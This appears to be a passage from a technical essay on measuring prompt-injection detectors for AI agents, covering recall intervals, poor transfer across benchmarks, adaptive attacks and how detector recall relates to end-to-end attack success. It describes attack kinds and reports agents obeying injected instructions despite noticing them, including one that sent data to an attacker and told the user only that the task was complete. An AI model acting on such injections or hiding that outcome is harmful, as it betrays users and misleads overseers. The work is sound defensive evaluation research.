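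These numbers come from counting each attack as a separate trial, whereas Kaur counts a campaign of linked probes as one. Kaur's method gives fewer trials, but one good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed attacks. In a hypothetical example, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If each fixed attack had a 0.1% chance of success against an unsafe system and a 0.05% chance against a safe one, a fixed test would need about 4,400 attacks, all unsuccessful, to shift the odds as much.

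A campaign that usually succeeds against safe systems as well is much less informative. If it succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns in a row shift the odds that a system is safe by a factor of only 7.6. Testers need to know a campaign's success rate against a known weak system, which Kaur calls a positive control, to interpret its failure. Few laboratories publish this rate. OpenAI could have used the version of Operator's monitor with 79% recall as a positive control by asking new red-teamers to attack both versions without telling them which was which.

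The outcome of Kaur's framework depends heavily on which two possibilities are compared. Operator's result favours 99% recall over 95% by 4.6 to 1, but it favours 99% over 98% by only 1.1 to 1. A company could therefore make the same result look strong or worthless by changing the alternative. Testers should base the choice on the smallest difference that would change a decision, and fix it before they see the results. Under Kaur's template, testers likewise state the smallest effect of interest in advance.

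Whether the attacks are independent matters as much as how many there are. If the 77 attacks came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, a detector with 95% recall would have about an 18% chance of catching them all, compared with 2% if the attacks were independent. A perfect score would then favour 99% recall over 95% by about 4 to 1 instead of 24 to 1.

Kaur also has to assume how common failures are, and acknowledges that published estimates are scarce. A detector has no single miss rate, since the rate changes with the threshold and with the attacks that testers choose. Testers can therefore get around the boundary by concentrating on difficult attacks. Even a fairly good detector will miss some of these, so a small set can separate good detectors from bad ones. Recall on such a set will be lower than recall on ordinary attacks, so it is useful for comparisons but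 not as an estimate of performance in use. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive attacks can find rare failures more efficiently than the theorems assume.

### What a report should include

There is still little official guidance on these points. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, notes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends power analysis and suggests keeping test questions private. The document excludes red-team testing from its scope.

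Kaur's reporting template is more specific, with 22 fields for each category of harm. Some fields, such as the success rate of a campaign against a safe system, require extra experiments. The table lists a shorter minimum set of fields for a detector and compares it with what OpenAI published about Operator's monitor.

| Information | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Number of attacks tested and missed | 77 and 1 |
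| Unit of analysis, and how many units are related | Injection attempts; no number of sessions or distinct techniques |
| Source of the attacks | Red-teaming sessions; no account of how OpenAI selected the attempts |
| Number and source of harmless items, and how many the detector flagged | 13,704 screens from normal use and 46 flags; nothing on the items behind the 90% precision |
| Threshold, and when the developers set it | Tuned for high recall; no value or date |
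| Confidence interval and method | None, although readers can calculate one from the counts |
| Whether the developers had used the attacks to build or update the detector | Not stated |

The counts are the most useful entry because readers can calculate recall and an interval from them, but can't recover the counts from a rounded percentage. The last entry is the most important omission because readers can't tell from the published numbers whether the monitor had already learned from the same attacks.

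Companies should also leave out figures that rest on almost no data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, reports an interval for every miss rate but estimates the severity of a detector's misses only when there are at least ten. Under that rule, OpenAI could have reported the monitor's recall but could not have described its typical miss from one borderline example.

### When a small set is enough

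Refuting a claim of near-perfect recall takes far fewer attacks than supporting one. A detector with 99% recall has a 3.6% chance of missing two or more of 30 independent attacks, so two misses are good evidence against the claim. Supporting the same claim takes at least 299 attacks. With 77 attacks, three misses are enough to cast doubt on a claim of 99% recall, and two on a claim of 99.9%.

The attacks have to come from the population that the claim describes. If red-teamers try thousands of attacks and publish only the two that worked, those two misses are little help in estimating the detector's average recall. But a single reproducible miss is enough to refute a claim that the detector stops every attack. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", and their objections to comparing success rates do not apply to it. Related attacks also need care, because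 two misses on versions of one trick may come from a single weakness.

Small sets can also be enough to detect large differences. If OpenAI measured its one-day update on the same 77 attacks, the monitor's misses fell from 16 to one. If the update caught 15 more attacks and missed none that were caught before, the exact p-value is 0.00006. The improvement on those attacks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not extend to new ones.

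Testers can stop as soon as a detector can no longer pass. In a test of 473 attacks that allows one miss, they can stop at the second miss, which a detector with 90% recall would reach after an average of 20 attacks. Stopping this way does not make it easier for a weak detector to pass, so a company can plan a large test and still reject a poor detector after running only a few of the attacks.

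## Whether recall carries over to other attacks

The 95% interval for the recall of Operator's monitor, 93.0% to 99.8%, applies to attacks drawn from the same source as the 77 that OpenAI tested. It accounts for chance in which attacks the red-teamers wrote, but not for a different group of attackers, an unfamiliar kind of web page or a trick that nobody in those sessions tried. Several studies have tested detectors on more than one collection of attacks, and a detector that catches nearly everything in one can miss almost everything in another.

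### More attacks from the same source

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts in total. The attacks include injections, attempts to extract secrets and plain requests for harmful content. The detectors are probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations as it reads a text. For six of the datasets, Fomin compared the results of a probe that had trained on other texts from the same dataset with those of a probe that had trained on every dataset except that one.

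The largest of the six datasets, Mosscap, consists of attempts to get a password out of a model. The probe trained on Mosscap caught 99.5% of 27,728 new Mosscap attacks, with a 95% interval of 99.4% to 99.6%. The probe trained without Mosscap caught 79.4%. The smallest dataset had 116 test items. Accuracy there was 80.2% with training on the same source and 77.7% without, and the interval for the first figure, 72% to 86%, includes the second. Mosscap's larger test set gave a much narrower interval, but its same-source result was a much worse guide to performance on a source missing from the training data.

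A simple formula explains why. Suppose a company tests a detector on n attacks from one source, and uses the result to estimate average recall over many sources. If r is the average recall, the variance of that estimate is roughly

variance between sources + r(1 − r) ÷ n

More attacks from the same source reduce only the second term. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks. When each was left out of training in turn, recall on it ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%, with a mean of 73% and a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. With 77 attacks from one source, the standard error of the estimate would be 21.8 points, and with 10,000 it would still be 21.2. Two of the six datasets consist of harmful requests rather than injections or password extraction, but the standard deviation among the other four is still 18 points.

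Fomin suspected that the probes were partly recognising datasets instead of attacks. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time. If a dataset contains only attacks, recognising it is enough to give the right answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a dataset that was half attacks and half harmless text. Removing the features that looked most like shortcuts barely changed the results, and Fomin does not claim that those features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

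### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

Fomin built the probes for the experiment. Liu studied the same question by testing fifteen detectors that anyone can download and two general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges.

Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks, so Liu ran those calls directly, with no language model and no attacker, and recorded what the tools returned. This gave 339 outputs from 97 tasks, all harmless because nobody had planted anything in the simulated accounts.

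Liu planted AgentDojo's attack templates wherever the benchmark allows, ran the same calls again, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean run's output. Liu had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo rearranges line breaks when it formats an output, so the search missed every copy of one template and labelled those outputs harmless. A detector that caught them would have seemed to raise false alarms.

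Liu did the same with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and got 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu added instructions from a separate collection, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller could write, and got 584 injected outputs. The third benchmark, BIPIA, inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers to coding questions. Liu used 1,200 harmless BIPIA texts and 2,435 injected ones.

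The table gives recall for six of the detectors, each at a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless items in that benchmark. The last two columns give the false-positive rate at each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
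| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. A company that chose it for its BIPIA score and then set a strict threshold would have had almost no protection on AgentDojo's tasks. Results also differed between the two agent benchmarks. Prismor did well on AgentDojo and badly on τ-bench, and Sheltron did the opposite.

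Liu measured the agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation unrelated to τ-bench. It is the share of detector pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For recall, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. A value of 0.28 means that the two benchmarks ranked about 64% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

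None of these three correlations is statistically significant. With only fifteen detectors, a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the study is too small to distinguish a weak relationship from none. The results do make a strong relationship unlikely, at least between BIPIA and AgentDojo.

False alarms were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks. The correlation was 0.67, which means that about five in six pairs of detectors ranked in the same order on both. The rates still differed. PIGuard's false alarms would have blocked 59.8% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 20.9% on τ-bench. False-alarm rates on ordinary text did not predict the rates on either benchmark. ProtectAI's second classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A company can measure false alarms on its own agent's tool outputs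 without any attacks to test.

Changing the attack wording affected recall less than changing the benchmark did. When Liu replaced the three AgentDojo templates with five others and kept the same tasks, recall rose by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points for every detector in the table. A red-team set that varies the wording of attacks but always puts them in the same kind of document may therefore miss the larger source of error.

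The two judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, but only 14.9% and 8.3% on BIPIA. Liu's prompt may partly explain the gap, because it was worded to check whether the text was trying to get the assistant to do something extra. Some BIPIA attacks instead change how the assistant answers the user's own question, and the Qwen judge caught 1% of those. Liu tried only one prompt. The judges might have caught more attacks with a broader question, possibly with more false alarms.

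### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's training data includes text from BIPIA, which explains its high score on that benchmark. Liu searched the published training data for text from the benchmarks and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half, and 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

None of the attacks in BIPIA's test half appeared in the training data, and Liu's main results use only that half. But the training and test halves came from the same generator, and BIPIA inserts both into the same kinds of document. Excluding the attacks that PIGuard might have seen lowered its recall only from 97.9% to 95.1%. A held-out set with no copied attacks can therefore still show little about how a detector handles attacks from a different source.

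A second overlap let Liu separate the effect of the attack text from that of the document around it. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. Liu used all 62 in the τ-bench test. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Training on the attack text apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it inside tool outputs.

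That comparison is weaker than it looks from the two percentages, because only nine of the attacks were new to PIGuard. Each attack appeared in about nine outputs, and results for the same attack are probably correlated. Assuming a correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 25 percentage points in favour of the unseen attacks to 18 points in favour of the seen ones. Training on the attack text could therefore have helped a fair amount without it being visible in this test. The nine new attacks may also have been easier to detect than the rest.

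The Horizon-Labs detector is better evidence that the setting matters. It had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks, yet Liu checked five training datasets and found no BIPIA or InjecAgent attack and no AgentDojo template in them. Those datasets contain documents and tool responses with planted instructions, which is roughly what a detector in an agent reads. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form.

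The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had published enough for an audit, and the search found exact copies, not paraphrases. Liu also chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench, and putting them in product reviews or sellers' messages might have favoured other detectors. Both agent benchmarks use invented records that are tidier than real web pages, and the study left out commercial detectors available only as online services.

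Small changes in input format can greatly change a detector's false-positive rate. Sheltron accepts a tag for the source of each text. On τ-bench's harmless outputs, its false-positive rate was 85.6% with the tag "other" and 4.4% with "tool_result". At the default threshold, removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed its recall. But with the threshold set to give a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the attacks.

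### New subjects and difficult harmless text

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) varies the subject matter and the form of a text separately. Its 40,479 different prompts, all in English, are divided into a main collection and several stress tests. Shire and Kim evaluated seven detectors, three of which they trained on the main collection. They trained each of these five times with different random seeds to see how much the results depended on chance.

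One of the three, DistilBERT, a small language model trained here as a classifier, caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language. It caught an average of 43.5% of the 250 attacks phrased in programming terms. A plain word-count model caught 91.6% of the same 250, so most of them could be recognised.

Recall on the programming attacks varied widely among the five copies of DistilBERT, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, while sampling error with 250 attacks is only about three points. On the ordinary test, their F1 scores varied by about 0.002. Two detectors can therefore score almost the same on familiar data and quite differently on a new subject. The 43.5% figure might have been different with another author's attacks, since one language model wrote all the programming attacks from a fixed prompt.

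Harmless text caused the most trouble. The best of the three detectors, based on DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test but flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had selected from public collections for discussing security, system prompts and similar topics. None of the three detectors, at any threshold or in any training run, combined an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false-positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so 31.4% does not predict the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. It may be closer to the rate a security team would see if its agent mostly read about prompt injection.

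Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts, written to resemble attacks, to the training data and retrained the detector. Its false-positive rate on 600 similar prompts that they had also written fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the 872 prompts from public collections, the rate only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%, so a test using only their own prompts would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved. Increasing the number of added prompts from 100 to 419 did not steadily lower the rate on the public prompts.

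In the stress test for disguised attacks, the DeBERTa detector caught 98.7% of 405 attacks that used tricks such as replacing letters with similar-looking ones. This result is easy to overrate because, as Shire and Kim point out, the training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so the score measures performance on familiar tricks.

### Attacks without explicit instructions

WAInjectBench, the benchmark for web agents by Liu and colleagues (a different Liu), sorts attacks by how they work. It contains 991 malicious texts, 2,022 malicious images, 2,707 harmless texts and 948 harmless images. Two people checked whether each malicious text contained an explicit instruction. The benchmark covers twelve detection methods, some of which combine several detectors.

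Detection depended heavily on whether the attack gave an explicit instruction. One group of attacks hides text in a web page to trick an agent into entering the user's personal details. PromptArmor, the general-purpose model that looks for injected instructions, caught 57 of the 62 attacks in this group that gave an explicit instruction and none of the 186 that did not. None of the five text detectors caught any of these 186. If the 186 were independent, the rule of three would put the detectors' combined recall on such attacks below about 1.6%.

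A red-team set made up only of explicit instructions would have missed this weakness, however many attacks it held. A set that includes both kinds of attack can also mislead readers who see only the overall recall. PromptArmor caught 27.7% of all the malicious texts, but its average recall would be 43% if each of the benchmark's eight groups of text counted equally. Both figures come from the same detector answers and differ only in how much weight each group gets.

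Recall also depends on what the detector reads. The text detectors together caught three of 216 malicious pop-ups, while GPT-4o, given screenshots of the same pages, caught 163. GPT-4o caught none of 500 screenshots in which the attack was a change to the image too slight for a person to notice. Operator's monitor watched screenshots, so separate results for visible text and altered images would have been informative, but OpenAI published only the total.

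Liu and colleagues trained one text detector on web attacks, using half of the malicious comments and posts. This raised its recall on the other half to 90%, but its recall on every other kind of attack was zero.

### The same page in another form

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one possible explanation for such differences by showing detectors the same pages in several forms. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection, so a detector can't succeed by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of page. Each page is provided as HTML code, Markdown (simplified text), an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use) and a screenshot. Chen and colleagues checked that the injection survived in all four.

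Most of the injections (32,187) came from real pages that Perplexity's AI browser visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The rest came from *BrowseSafe* (2025), an earlier benchmark. Position on the page had already affected detection in that benchmark, where attacks in HTML comments were easier to detect than attacks in visible areas such as page footers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*.

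In the new benchmark, detector rankings by F1 on HTML and on Markdown had a Kendall's τ of 0.79. That is much higher than the 0.01 to 0.31 Liu found between benchmarks, although the two studies used different detectors and measures. Changing only a page's format seems to affect rankings less than changing the attacks and documents together.

Individual detectors' recall could still change a great deal with the form of the page. GPT-5.4 nano flagged about 95% of attacked pages when given HTML but only 25% when given screenshots, as calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates. Its false-positive rate also fell, from 48% to 7%, so some of the difference is because it flagged screenshots less often in general. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in the text form where it did best, and 87.7% when a flag on any of the three text forms counted. Running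 a detector on several forms of a page would catch more attacks, but it could also raise more false alarms, because a harmless page could be flagged in any of them.

A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on 29,500 of the pairs scored highest. On the remaining pairs, its recall works out at about 98% for HTML, 94% for Markdown and 92% for the accessibility tree. The test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, so this result resembles PIGuard's on BIPIA. The other models in the comparison received only a written policy, without this advantage. A test on WAInjectBench or AgentDojo would show how much of the small detector's lead is due to familiarity with the collection.

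The way the benchmark selected its real attacks may also raise recall. A page became a candidate only if Perplexity's existing classifier flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns. Three language models then voted on whether it contained an injection, and one of them, GPT-5.5, was also among the models tested. The benchmark therefore lacks the attacks that all these filters missed, which a new detector would be most likely to miss too.

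Little is known about how well recall carries over between languages. In 24.4% of the pairs in BrowseSafe++, the injection shares no language with the page around it, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not. Chen and colleagues recorded both languages but did not report recall separately for these pages. About 89% of the pages have an injection at least partly in English, so even this large collection has few examples for most other languages. For example, only 18 test pages have an injection in Korean. OpenAI's testers spoke two dozen languages between them, and 77 attempts spread across all of those would average about three per language.

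Attacks also change over time. Chen and colleagues classified each real injection by type, place on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by late September 2026. One type, where the attacker tries to give the agent a new role, rose from 21.4% of new injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. A recall figure from January 2025, such as Operator's, was measured without any of these later attacks.

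### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

All the results above come from fixed attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that looked strong on fixed attacks, including detectors, have done much worse against attackers who adapt. Recall on a fixed set is therefore best read as an upper bound on recall against a determined attacker, which is how Liu describes the detection rates for all fifteen detectors.

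The bound does not extend to other fixed sets. PIGuard's recall is 2.1% on AgentDojo but 95.1% on BIPIA. *RAISED* treats fixed-attack and adaptive tests as answering different questions, and limits its own claims to fixed attacks. Its attempt at an adaptive test made no progress against most combinations of model and defence. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, because a failed attack may reflect a weak attacker.

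Fixed sets have practical advantages over adaptive tests. Anyone can rerun the same set to check a result. Shire and Kim publish a digital fingerprint of each file in PIDS-Bench so that later users can confirm the files haven't changed. A developer can also rerun a fixed set after every update to see which attacks the detector has stopped catching.

They also allow two detectors to be compared case by case with McNemar's test. An adaptive attacker produces different attacks for each detector, so the cases no longer match, and a difference in results may come from the attacker's luck or effort. BrowseSafe++ extends the pairing to false alarms by including, for each attack, a harmless page that matches it in every other respect.

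If a detector misses half of a fixed set of attacks that nobody designed to defeat it, there is little need to hire an expert attacker to show that it is weak. A good result has to be checked on attacks from other sources. OpenAI could have grouped its 77 attempts by session or technique, adjusted the monitor using all but one group, measured recall on the group left out, and repeated this for each group. The groups would have been small and the intervals wide, but the results would have given some evidence about recall on new attacks, which the published 99% does not.

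## From detector recall to attack success against the agent

Testers cannot work out how often attacks succeed from a detector's recall alone, even if recall is the same on new attacks. They also need to know which attacks work on the agent and what happens after the detector flags one.

### How recall and attack success are related

Suppose that every flag stops the attack. An attack then succeeds only if it would have worked without the detector and the detector misses it:

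end-to-end success = success without the detector × miss rate on working attacks

Published recall gives the miss rate on all attacks. That rate can replace the last term only if the detector's misses are unrelated to whether an attack works. The table shows possible outcomes for 100 attacks, 20 of which work, and a detector with 90% recall.

| The ten missed attacks | Working attacks caught | Recall on working attacks | End-to-end success |
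|---|---|---|---|
| None of them works | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Two of them work, the same share as in the whole set | 18 of 20 | 90% | 2% |
| All of them work | 10 of 20 | 50% | 10% |

An attack has to get past the detector to succeed, so the end-to-end success rate can't be higher than the overall miss rate (one minus recall), which is 10% here.

Agents don't always react to an attack in the same way, so "working" is often a matter of degree. If s is an attack's chance of success without the detector and m is its chance of being missed, end-to-end success is

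average of (s × m) = average s × average m + covariance of s and m

The covariance is positive if the attacks that work best are also the hardest to detect. In the three rows of the table it is −2, 0 and +8 percentage points.

An attack that the detector misses may or may not succeed against the agent. If an attacker encodes an instruction so heavily that the detector can't decode it, the agent may not be able to either, in which case the miss is harmless. But an instruction that resembles an ordinary business request may both evade the detector and succeed against the agent.

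### Fewer cases to count

Testers can measure recall on working attacks by running the agent on every attack with the detector off, keeping the attacks that work, and counting how many of those the detector catches. This discards most of the sample. If 15 of 77 attacks work and the detector catches 14, its recall on working attacks is 93%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99.8%.

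End-to-end success is easier to estimate because it uses all 77 attacks. One success in 77 is 1.3%, with an interval of 0.03% to 7.0%. But this rate depends on how many weak attacks are in the set. If the red-teamers added 77 attacks that never work, the end-to-end success rate would halve, while recall on working attacks would stay the same. Publishing both rates would let readers see whether a low success rate is due to the detector or to weak attacks.

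Testers need more attacks when the agent is more resistant. To claim 95% recall on working attacks, they need at least 59 of them, and the detector must catch them all. If a fifth of attacks work, red-teamers have to write about 295. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, tried 43 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with no defence running, and one worked. At that rate, 59 working attacks would take about 2,500 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios. If a model resists every attack in a set without help, testers can't use that set to measure a detector's recall on working attacks.

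For Operator's monitor, the observed recall on working attacks is 100%, because the only attempt it missed didn't work. How uncertain that figure is depends on how many of the other 76 attempts would have worked, which is unknown. The lower bound of the exact interval is 95.3% if all 76 would have worked, 78% if 15 would have, and 29% if only three would have. It is also unclear how reliably Operator resists the missed attempt. OpenAI didn't give the number of trials, and an attack that works one time in five fails a single trial 80% of the time.

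### Whether detectors miss the attacks that work

*Confidently Wrong* tests this relationship for detectors that read text. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, summarised 210 documents that each contained an injection. Some injections promoted scams or misinformation, while others changed the form of the answer, for example by replacing words with emoji or switching to another language. With no detector, 41% of the attacks worked on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one.

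Three public detectors then scored the same documents. Of the attacks that the two larger detectors missed, 38% to 44% worked, compared with 37% to 46% of the attacks they caught. The next table compares the observed end-to-end success rate with the rate predicted from overall recall. The overall miss rates and the predictions are calculated from the published counts.

| Detector and target model | All attacks missed | Working attacks missed | Predicted end-to-end success | Observed |
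|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, Qwen 7B | 68% | 64% | 28% | 26% |
| ProtectAI v2, Qwen 3B | 68% | 68% | 29% | 29% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), Qwen 7B | 56% | 60% | 23% | 25% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), Qwen 3B | 56% | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M), Qwen 7B | 95% | 97% | 39% | 40% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M), Qwen 3B | 95% | 98% | 41% | 42% |

Overall recall predicts end-to-end success to within about two percentage points in every row, so using it in the formula would have added little error for these detectors and attacks.

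The data do not rule out a moderate relationship, though. For Prompt Guard 2 (86M) and the larger model, 44% of the missed attacks worked and 37% of the caught ones did. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +20 percentage points. The 210 attacks belong to only seven categories, and emoji substitution worked every time on both models. A detector that tended to miss that category would have let through an unusually large share of working attacks. The models only wrote summaries, so none of the successful attacks made an agent take a harmful action.

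Detectors that monitor the agent's actions give a very different result. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds fake tools, with names such as "export_all_user_data", and fake passwords as traps for agents in AgentDojo's simulated tasks. It also lists the bank accounts, email domains and web addresses that the agent is allowed to use. The detector raises an alarm if the agent calls a fake tool, sends a fake password anywhere, or uses an account, domain or address that isn't on the list.

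On four models, the traps set off an alarm in only 25.8% to 36.5% of attack attempts. But on the two commercial models, they set off an alarm for 117 of 129 successful attacks (90.7%) on one and all 125 on the other. When the agent ignores an attack, it takes no suspicious action to flag, so the attempt counts as a miss. A reader who took the lower figures as recall would probably reject the detector, even though the misses of such a detector are mostly attacks that failed anyway.

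Overall recall is a poor guide to end-to-end success. On GPT-4o-mini, 129 of 512 attempts (25%) succeeded, and the detector raised no alarm in 64% of all attempts. Multiplying these rates predicts an end-to-end success rate of 16%, but only 12 attempts (2.3%) succeeded without setting off an alarm.

These counts don't match a separate comparison in which Rassul and Rashid report undefended attack success rates of 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini and zero for GPT-5-mini, the model with 125 successes in the main results. The two sets of results must use different attacks or different definitions of success. If the main results count a call to a fake tool as a successful attack, the detector would catch some successes by definition, and the 100% figure would be less impressive than it looks.

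Rassul and Rashid also wrote attacks meant to avoid the traps. The detector caught all 43 that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, 22 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3 and 12 of 17 on Llama 3.3. The exact interval for recall on Llama is 44% to 90%. The detector missed the other seven because Llama sometimes put spaces in a bank account number, which broke the comparison with the list, and DeepSeek put stolen passwords in a field that the detector didn't check. Recall on working attacks therefore depends on the agent as well as the detector, so a company that changes its agent's model has to measure recall again.

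The detector raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, which puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 0.79% if the runs are independent. But these were 97 tasks run five times each. If each task is counted once, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3%. A real company's list of approved accounts and addresses may also be less complete than one written for a simulation, which could cause more false alarms.

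### What happens after a flag

The formula so far assumes that a flag always stops the attack. If a share g of flagged working attacks succeed anyway, it becomes

end-to-end success = success without the detector × [miss rate on working attacks + recall on working attacks × g]

In the earlier example, 20% of attacks work and the detector catches 90% of those. If every flag blocks the attack, g is zero and end-to-end success is 2%. If the system pauses instead and users wrongly resume one time in ten, success rises to 3.8%, and if they resume half the time, to 11%. If the system only logs the flag, g is 100% and attacks succeed 20% of the time, the same as with no detector.

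A log can still help someone repair the damage later, especially since the agent may not report it. Shaw found that in the one attack that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent sent the data to the attacker and told the user only that the task was complete.

In March 2025, OpenAI released the model behind Operator to outside developers and kept the injection check, which it described as giving "early warning" of malicious instructions. The check would have the same recall whether a developer's software stopped at the warning or ignored it, but the rate of attack success would be very different.

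*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between noticing an attack and stopping it can be. They ran agents through 128 simulated workflows, each with an ordinary task and a malicious instruction hidden in a file, message or other material. They tested 14 combinations of six models and three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions), running each combination three times on every workflow.

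"Detection" in this study means that the agent's own model identified a specific security risk at some point during the run, as there was no separate detector. In four combinations, the model did so in more than 90% of runs, yet many of the attacks succeeded. The last column is calculated by assuming that every run without a detection was a successful attack, which gives the smallest possible overlap between detections and successful attacks.

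| Model and harness | Runs with a detection | Successful attacks | Runs with both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 on Nanobot | 99.7% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| MiniMax M3 on OpenClaw | 97.9% | 31.2% | 29.1% |
| MiniMax M3 on Nanobot | 94.8% | 26.8% | 21.6% |
| GLM-5.2 on OpenClaw | 92.2% | 54.7% | 46.9% |

GLM-5.2 on OpenClaw detected the danger but still did what the attacker wanted in at least 47% of runs. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts differed from human labels for detection about 14% of the time and from automatic checks of attack success about 10% of the time. The exact share of runs with both outcomes is therefore uncertain, but errors of that size can't explain all of these runs.

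Detection was still useful. Across the 12 combinations that Bai and colleagues compared, those with more detections had fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.71). GLM-5.2 on a third harness, Hermes, was one of the clear exceptions. It detected a risk in only 61.9% of runs, but attacks succeeded in 23.8% of runs, less than half the rate on OpenClaw. The harness also determines what the agent can do after it notices an attack.

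### Results with safeguards on and off

The most direct way to measure a detector's effect is to run the same agent with and without it. Anthropic did this for its browser agent, using an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table adds three other models and an older set of safeguards to the Opus 4.5 result from the first section.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
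|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards reduced successful attacks by 5% to 22%, and the improved ones by 80% to 86%. If the attacks had been the same in each column and the safeguards only blocked them, those reductions would equal recall on attacks that succeed without safeguards. But the attacker could adapt to the safeguards, so the attacks probably differed, and recall on a fixed set might have been higher.

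Each percentage comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, but at 100 attempts per environment, those could come from as few as 22 to 32 environments. The improvement is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but chance may explain the difference between 1.4% and 2.4%.

Safeguards can help much less in other settings. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of about a quarter. Allowing so many attempts makes a safeguard look weaker, as the next section explains.

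Few companies publish such comparisons. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and listed injection tests for four kinds of agent from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and none from Google.

A test that compares the agent with safeguards on and off should also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, because a detector that blocks everything would stop every attack. Shaw measured attack success and task completion for GPT-5.6 Terra, using 43 attacks and 52 harmless tasks. One defence was a second language model that checked each tool call against the user's request. Another limited the agent to the tools that the request seemed to need.

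| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
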